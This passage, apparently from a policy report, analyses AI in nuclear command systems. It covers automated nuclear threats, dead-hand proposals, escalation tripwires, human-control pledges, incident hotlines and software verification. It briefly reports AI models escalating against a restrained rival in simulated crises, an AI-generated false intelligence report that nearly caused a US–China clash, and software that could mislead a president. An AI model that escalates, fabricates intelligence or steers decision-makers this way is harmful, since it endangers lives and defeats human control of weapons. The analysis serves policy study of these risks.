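The difference appears once the leader has been through several such crises without a war, because he will reasonably conclude that the lower figure is more likely to be right. After seven, his estimate would have fallen to about 4.5% and he would no longer be deterred, whereas a known risk of 10% would have stayed at 10%. The true risk could still be 19%, since at that level there would be a 23% chance of getting through seven crises without a war.

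Uncertainty also deters only leaders who notice it. Johnson worries that a government may trust AI to forecast its rival's reaction, and so lose the doubt that would have made it cautious. Its leader might see a 3% chance of a nuclear response and go ahead, even if the number came from simulations that nobody had been able to check. Misplaced confidence also led European leaders into the First World War. According to AI Frontiers, they thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but the result was four years of stalemate in the trenches.

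A more serious problem is controlling the size of the risk. Schelling's strategy requires a risk large enough to frighten the enemy but small enough for the government creating it to bear. A government that doesn't know how its network will interact with its rival's cannot set that level. It may intend a 1% risk and create one of 19%. Because deterrence depends on the risk leaders perceive, the extra risk would endanger them without strengthening deterrence if they didn't know about it.

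A third country makes the danger harder to stop. Suppose the confrontation between the United States and China creates a 1% chance of nuclear war each day, and a separate exchange of alerts between the United States and Russia adds another 1%. The chance of war over 30 days is then about 45%. If China gives way at the start, it falls to 26%. If only the United States and China were involved, the same concession would reduce the chance from 26% to zero. China's concession therefore reduces the risk by less when there are three countries, and China may prefer to wait in the hope that Russia or the United States will give way first.

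Three networks might still deter better before a crisis begins, because a leader who foresees the 45% chance of nuclear war has more reason to avoid a confrontation than one who foresees the 26% chance. Schelling's argument is therefore stronger as a reason not to enter a crisis than as a way to end one. Klare's scenario starts with American and Chinese forces already fighting, so deterrence has already failed to prevent the confrontation.

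There is only modest historical evidence that a country can profit from creating such risks. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept their presence. India fought back and Pakistan's forces withdrew. Schwartz and Horowitz note that sceptics treat the war as a clear failure of nuclear blackmail.

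### An experiment on automated threats

Automation offers a more extreme version of Schelling's idea, because a machine can be programmed to launch even when doing so would be suicidal. In survey experiments with 117 British members of Parliament and about 1,860 British citizens, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated nuclear threat more convincing and whether it makes them back down.

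All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

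The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 citizens, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. Each citizen read only one version. The second survey used milder wording, because the first had stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The MPs took part in October 2024 and read both versions in random order, since there were too few to split into groups.

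| Effect of automating the threat | Citizens, first survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | Up 12.3 points | No clear change, about 39% either way |
| Estimated chance of accidental use if NATO does not attack | Up just over 13 points | No clear change |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | Support down about 9 points |

In the first survey, 20% of citizens strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat. The effects on both probability estimates appeared again in the second survey, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The 9-point change among MPs amounts to roughly ten people.

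The MPs thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions, so it is puzzling that they were more inclined to back down when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. If so, this is some direct evidence that uncertainty about the odds can deter. They also suggest that MPs could more easily explain to voters why they backed down if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

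Automation raised the citizens' estimate of the risk of nuclear use if NATO attacked, but it raised their estimate of the risk of accidental use by about as much if NATO did nothing. This is a problem for anyone considering such a threat, because automation hardly changed how much safer NATO could expect to be by staying out. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident might still push the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would persuade Russia to switch the system off, but not if the system would stay on for the rest of the occupation.

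In the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence somewhat inconsistent and say that the lack of any effect on the MPs' estimates limits the incentive to automate. They also note that MPs are not nuclear experts and that the findings may not apply outside a crisis. Their shorter account for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), is less cautious. It combines the survey results, reporting that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, although not all three surveys found both effects.

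A bigger limitation is that the respondents knew the system was on. Outside a survey, Russia would have to convince its enemies of that. Johnson compares the problem to the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A government that automates its response may have no way to prove to its enemies that it has done so. It then takes on all the danger of the threat without the deterrent benefit. Showing the enemy the software might help, but it would also reveal how to fool it.

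### An American dead hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand", an AI-based system that could detect an attack and direct the response at machine speed, following decisions made in advance. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. If an enemy knew that retaliation would come even after a successful strike on Washington, it would have less reason to attempt one. Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated the proposal.

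This use of automation is more defensive than the threat in the Estonian scenario, because it aims to guarantee retaliation rather than to win territory. It also keeps a human decision in a sense, since a president would have chosen the responses beforehand, though without knowing the circumstances.

Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI in general, rejected the idea within weeks. Participants in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, also thought that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command, but that Russia does.

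An American system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Russia's Perimeter does, would add little to what submarines at sea already provide. If it acted on warning instead, it could start a war over a false alarm, with nobody able to question the data. Lowther and McGiffin's concern about lost time points towards acting on warning, which is the more dangerous choice.

Analysts disagree about which governments would be tempted to replace officers with machines. Johnson thinks an authoritarian ruler who fears a coup, or doubts that his weapons would survive an attack, might prefer a machine to officers he does not trust. AI Frontiers argues that such rulers are the least likely to give power to anyone or anything else. The Soviet leaders' refusal to remove the crew from Perimeter supports the second view, but it is a single case, and those leaders trusted more of their officers than some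 rulers do.

Nobody in the British surveys considered what would happen if both sides automated their threats. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws away his steering wheel wins only because the other driver can still swerve. If Russia and the United States each had a system that launched automatically at a set point, neither leader could end a confrontation by backing down once both systems had started to respond.

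## Can the three powers manage the risk?

The United States, Russia and China may be able to manage the risk even though they can't foresee how their command networks would react to one another. Their officials know several ways a crisis could get worse, such as a false alarm or an alert that provokes another alert. A measure helps if it keeps one of these from worsening the crisis. It helps more if a country can adopt it alone, or if rivals can check that the country has done so.

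| Measure | What it would interrupt | If one power adopts it alone | Can rivals check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of human control | A launch that no person decided on | Protects that power from its own machines | No |
| Escalation tripwire | Automated responses that outrun people | Can stop a spiral, but a rival may exploit it | Hardly |
| Separating analytic AI from launch systems | A fault or intrusion that reaches the weapons | Works | Only by inspecting hardware |
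| Longer decision time | A launch on a false alarm | Works if enough forces would survive an attack | Partly, where warheads are in storage |
| Incident channel | An accident that looks deliberate | Useless without a partner | Only by what the sender does next |

### Promises about the launch decision

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The United States had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting included the broader statement that "AI must be kept under human control".

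Russia has joined neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, describes Moscow as cautious about formal limits on nuclear command systems because they could reduce its military freedom of action. A government that thinks an automated threat frightens its enemies also has a reason to refuse such limits.

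By a generous count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. These claims are compatible because a statement in a speech or communiqué can be on the record without being binding.

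In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. According to the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, it calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and rules out strikes that AI initiates on its own. Well over 100 states voted for the resolution, fewer than ten voted against it and more than 40 abstained. Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development.

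The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Human control of a program that schedules satellite maintenance means something different from human control of a launch order. But governments that dislike vague wording can propose clearer wording, and the United States and China had agreed on a clear sentence a year earlier. General Assembly resolutions are also not binding, so a vote in favour would have had few legal consequences.

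Even if every government kept its promise to leave the launch decision to a person, warnings and lists of options could still mislead that person. Suppose a president has eight minutes to decide. Software has combined the satellite and radar data and reports a 91% chance of an attack. The true figure is 9%, because a tenth of the two sensors' false alarms have a common cause, which the software doesn't account for. Another program has ranked the possible responses by how many American missiles would survive, which puts waiting for impact fifth. The officer has time to explain only the top three, and the president picks one of them.

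A promise covering these earlier steps would have to be much more specific. For example, a government could promise that data from at least one sensor will always reach its officers without passing through AI, and that every list of options will include waiting. The 2024 statement contains no such promise.

A country benefits from keeping a promise to leave launch decisions to humans even if its rivals make no such promise, because a launch by its own machines would probably bring retaliation. Its rivals benefit too, but they will feel safer only if they believe the promise, and they can't verify it from outside. Four decades after the Soviet Union put its Perimeter launch system into service, outsiders still don't know whether a crew makes the final decision.

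### When a tripwire works and when it backfires

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI suggested that countries build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, so that a conflict could not escalate past a set point without human approval. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, has called for similar safeguards.

A tripwire works well against a rival that is only reacting. In the two-sided model, suppose the United States and China both have a reaction strength of 1.2, and each response takes five minutes. An American exercise raises the alert level by 1 unit. China's network responds with a rise of 1.2, the American network with 1.44 and China's with 1.73. The next American rise would be 2.07, but the American software has a tripwire that stops any automated rise above 2. Twenty minutes after the exercise began, the software halts and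 alerts an officer, who decides to wait. China's network detects no new rise, so it does not respond either. The rises on both sides total about 5.4 units. Without the tripwire, they would have reached about 48 within the hour.

With only two countries, an American halt was enough to end the spiral without any action by China, because a loop between two countries needs both of them. With three countries at a reaction strength of 1.2, an American halt would leave Russia and China still driving each other upward. At a reaction strength of 0.6, three countries would still spiral if each responded to both of its rivals, but an American halt would end the spiral because the exchange between Russia and China would fade.

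Suppose the rival wants to win territory and isn't afraid of an attack. The United States and China each have 60 armed drones over the Taiwan Strait. The American drones must stop firing after ten losses until an officer gives them permission to continue, which takes five minutes. Chinese officers have learned this rule from earlier clashes. They shoot down ten drones, wait for the halt, and then destroy eight a minute. By the time the American officer gives permission, only ten American drones are left.

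Payne's simulated crises showed the same weakness, where other models learned to escalate against GPT-5.2 because its restraint made this safe. Engineers can reduce the danger by choosing what the tripwire stops. If the drones can keep defending themselves but need approval to attack ships or bases, China gains much less from its attack, and a person still decides whether to take the steps most likely to lead to nuclear war. Keeping the threshold secret would also make the tripwire harder to exploit, but a tripwire can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it.

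Both countries would be safer if they set their tripwires at the same points. But no outside authority could halt both sides at once, as the Chicago exchange halted trading in 2010, and neither country could be sure that the other had left its tripwire switched on.

### Separate systems and longer decisions

Another proposal is to keep the AI that analyses intelligence physically apart from the systems that launch weapons. Pravda.Ru describes a version in which intelligence reaches command centres only through "data diodes" with a human operator at each. A data diode is hardware that lets information travel in one direction only, such as an optical cable with a transmitter but no receiver at one end. This version also includes analogue fuses and mechanical locks that need two keys.

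A data diode would make it much harder for a hacker or a faulty program to operate the weapons directly, but it would do little about false alarms, because it passes a false report to the command centre as readily as a true one. The operator might catch the error, but could also defer to the software.

Separate warning data, like the direct sensor feeds that exposed the false attack of 1979, would help more with false alarms. A country that kept one such feed free of AI could use it to check a warning even if the same software error affected all the others. It could do this without any agreement and would benefit whatever its rivals did. Rivals could confirm that the feed was free of AI only by inspecting the wiring of a warning centre, which no government is likely to allow.

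Longer decision times would help with almost every kind of false alarm. Suppose officers can dismiss half of the remaining false alarms every five minutes. A quarter would be left after ten minutes, and about 6% after 20. If the supposed missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive, waiting that long would resolve the rest, because nothing would land. A leader who waits for impact therefore can't start a nuclear war over a false report of missiles, however convincing the software makes it.

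A government can gain time to decide by giving up launch on warning, or by storing warheads away from their missiles, as China has traditionally done. Giving up launch on warning protects a country from its own false alarms even if its rivals keep the option. But rivals can't verify a change in policy that leaves the missiles ready to fire. Stored warheads are somewhat easier to check, because satellites may detect the vehicles that would carry them back to the missiles.

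Those vehicles are also the main problem with storing warheads. In a crisis, each government would want to return its warheads to its missiles before the other did, and the movement would look like preparation for an attack. Storage could therefore make peacetime safer but a crisis more dangerous. Keeping the missiles armed but waiting to launch them avoids this race, but leaves them exposed to destruction in their silos. The United States can accept that risk because it has submarines at sea. China has less reason to expect enough of its smaller force to survive, and its early-warning programme is moving it towards launching sooner.

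### The incident channel

An accident is less dangerous if the country responsible can explain it quickly. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. War on the Rocks reports that American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

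After Trump and Xi met, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American statement promises the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese statement "in" November. The American statement also calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which reports on a speech Bessent gave that November, the two countries were still setting up the channel. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

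War on the Rocks treats the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and helps them communicate. The arrangement has no enforcement or verification. The Cold War record is modestly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

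Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, because of an untrue intelligence report that AI had produced. If this is accurate, it is the closest real example of the danger from fabricated reports. The new direct channel could help in such a case, but only if someone doubted the report enough to call.

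A hotline is most useful when the caller describes something that the other side's satellites can confirm, because a call alone doesn't prove good intentions. Suppose American officers see Chinese missile launchers leaving their garrisons and put the chance of a planned attack at 50%. Beijing calls to say that faulty software ordered the move. If a government planning an attack would be just as likely to make that call as an innocent one, the estimate should stay at 50%. If an innocent government would call 90% of the time and an attacker only 30%, the estimate falls to 25%. Now suppose satellites also show the launchers returning to their garrisons. If an innocent government would order this 90% of the time and an attacker 5%, the estimate falls below 2%.

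People also have to be willing to use the channel. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for talking regularly before any emergency. Regular contact wouldn't guarantee that Chinese officials answered a call, but they would at least know who was calling and why.

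The governments may not have much to report, either. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million. China's government has broad power over its technology companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies. These weaknesses are serious for incidents that begin in a company's laboratory. They matter less for errors in military software, which armed forces should be able to detect themselves but may want to keep secret.

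The channel also leaves out Russia. If faulty software sent American bombers into the air, an explanation to Beijing wouldn't reassure Russian officers who had detected the same aircraft. Washington would have to send a second message to Moscow through the older US-Russian links.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In November 2026 it seemed that Russia might join an agreement on nuclear AI. On 11 November Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the three countries were seeking an agreement to control AI in the nuclear sphere. The subject might come up if their leaders met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that Russia was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament but said that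 China opposed having it on the agenda.

Before the summit, the governments had confirmed only that they were consulting on the format and agenda of a meeting, according to Fakti.bg. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute, told Lenta.ru that it would be unwise for the leaders to discuss AI in critical weapons systems at the meeting (*Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили*, 2026).

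Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) doesn't mention AI. The first three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

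The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for this dialogue and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Xi urged the three countries to create mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, but the declaration did not establish any.

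Russia's part in any talks on nuclear AI remains unconfirmed. Putin said that the three leaders had discussed threats from AI, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026). At a press conference transcribed in Ivanov's *Владимир Путин*, Putin claimed mutual understanding, if not agreement, on a number of key subjects. Neither remark is a Russian promise about AI in nuclear command. Russia does have another forum for the subject. Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include Russia, are holding closed consultations on AI risks.

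Bessent announced a more specific commitment between Trump and Xi alone. He told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed people should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump was vaguer, saying that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to the Korea Times, and that both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

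Bessent's two phrases set very different limits. If people must take part in "any" military decision, the rule covers jamming a satellite link or firing an interceptor. If it applies only to "major" actions, both governments could exempt the fast exchanges in which machines are most likely to escalate before people understand what is happening. The word "involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who only watches a screen.

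On either reading, the agreement, if kept, would stop JADC2 from deciding by itself to use tactical nuclear weapons, the most dramatic step in Klare's scenario. Software could still advise a frightened president to use them.

### Can anyone check software?

Governments can count missiles because they are large and take time to build and move. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. Inspectors can't count software this way. As Pravda.Ru notes, satellites can't see it, and a military can install a new version after the inspectors leave. Even if inspectors received a copy of a program, they would also need proof that the military's network ran the same one.

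Even a perfect inspection of a language model's code and the billions of numbers inside it wouldn't reveal how it will respond in a crisis. A country that let a rival test its warning software would also teach the rival how to fool it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that weapons inspections in general must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that they help the other side attack. For AI in a command network, there may be no level of access that satisfies both conditions.

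Governments could check some things around the software, such as records of human approval. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to do this for autonomous weapons. A military would keep a sealed record of each attack, including who approved it, and immediately give the other side a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a dispute, the military would hand over the record and inspectors would compare it with the code. The check could show that nobody had rewritten the record of an officer's approval, but not that the officer had understood what he was approving. It would also come too late to stop a nuclear war.

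Perry World House argues that how long an agreement on AI stays relevant depends on how fast armed forces adopt the technology, which they do much more slowly than companies develop it. It is responding to the common objection that AI will make any agreement obsolete within months. A military must fit a new tool into its training, doctrine and routines before the tool changes how it fights. Agreements reached now would therefore cover capabilities that will still be changing for years. Perry World House adds that some commercial testing standards are already public, so governments could refer to them without revealing classified programs.

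The reply is persuasive about nuclear command, where much American equipment is still analogue. It is less persuasive about conventional targeting, where American staff were using Claude within a year of the Pentagon's contract with its developer. Slow adoption also doesn't make software easier to verify, so an agreement could stay relevant for ten years without either side knowing whether the other was complying.

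Verification is less important when a country mainly wants to protect itself from its own mistakes. The United States doesn't need to inspect Chinese software before it keeps a separate radar feed or decides to wait for impact. Both countries would be safer if China did the same, but neither has to wait for the other. Soviet leaders kept a human crew in Perimeter without a treaty or foreign inspectors.
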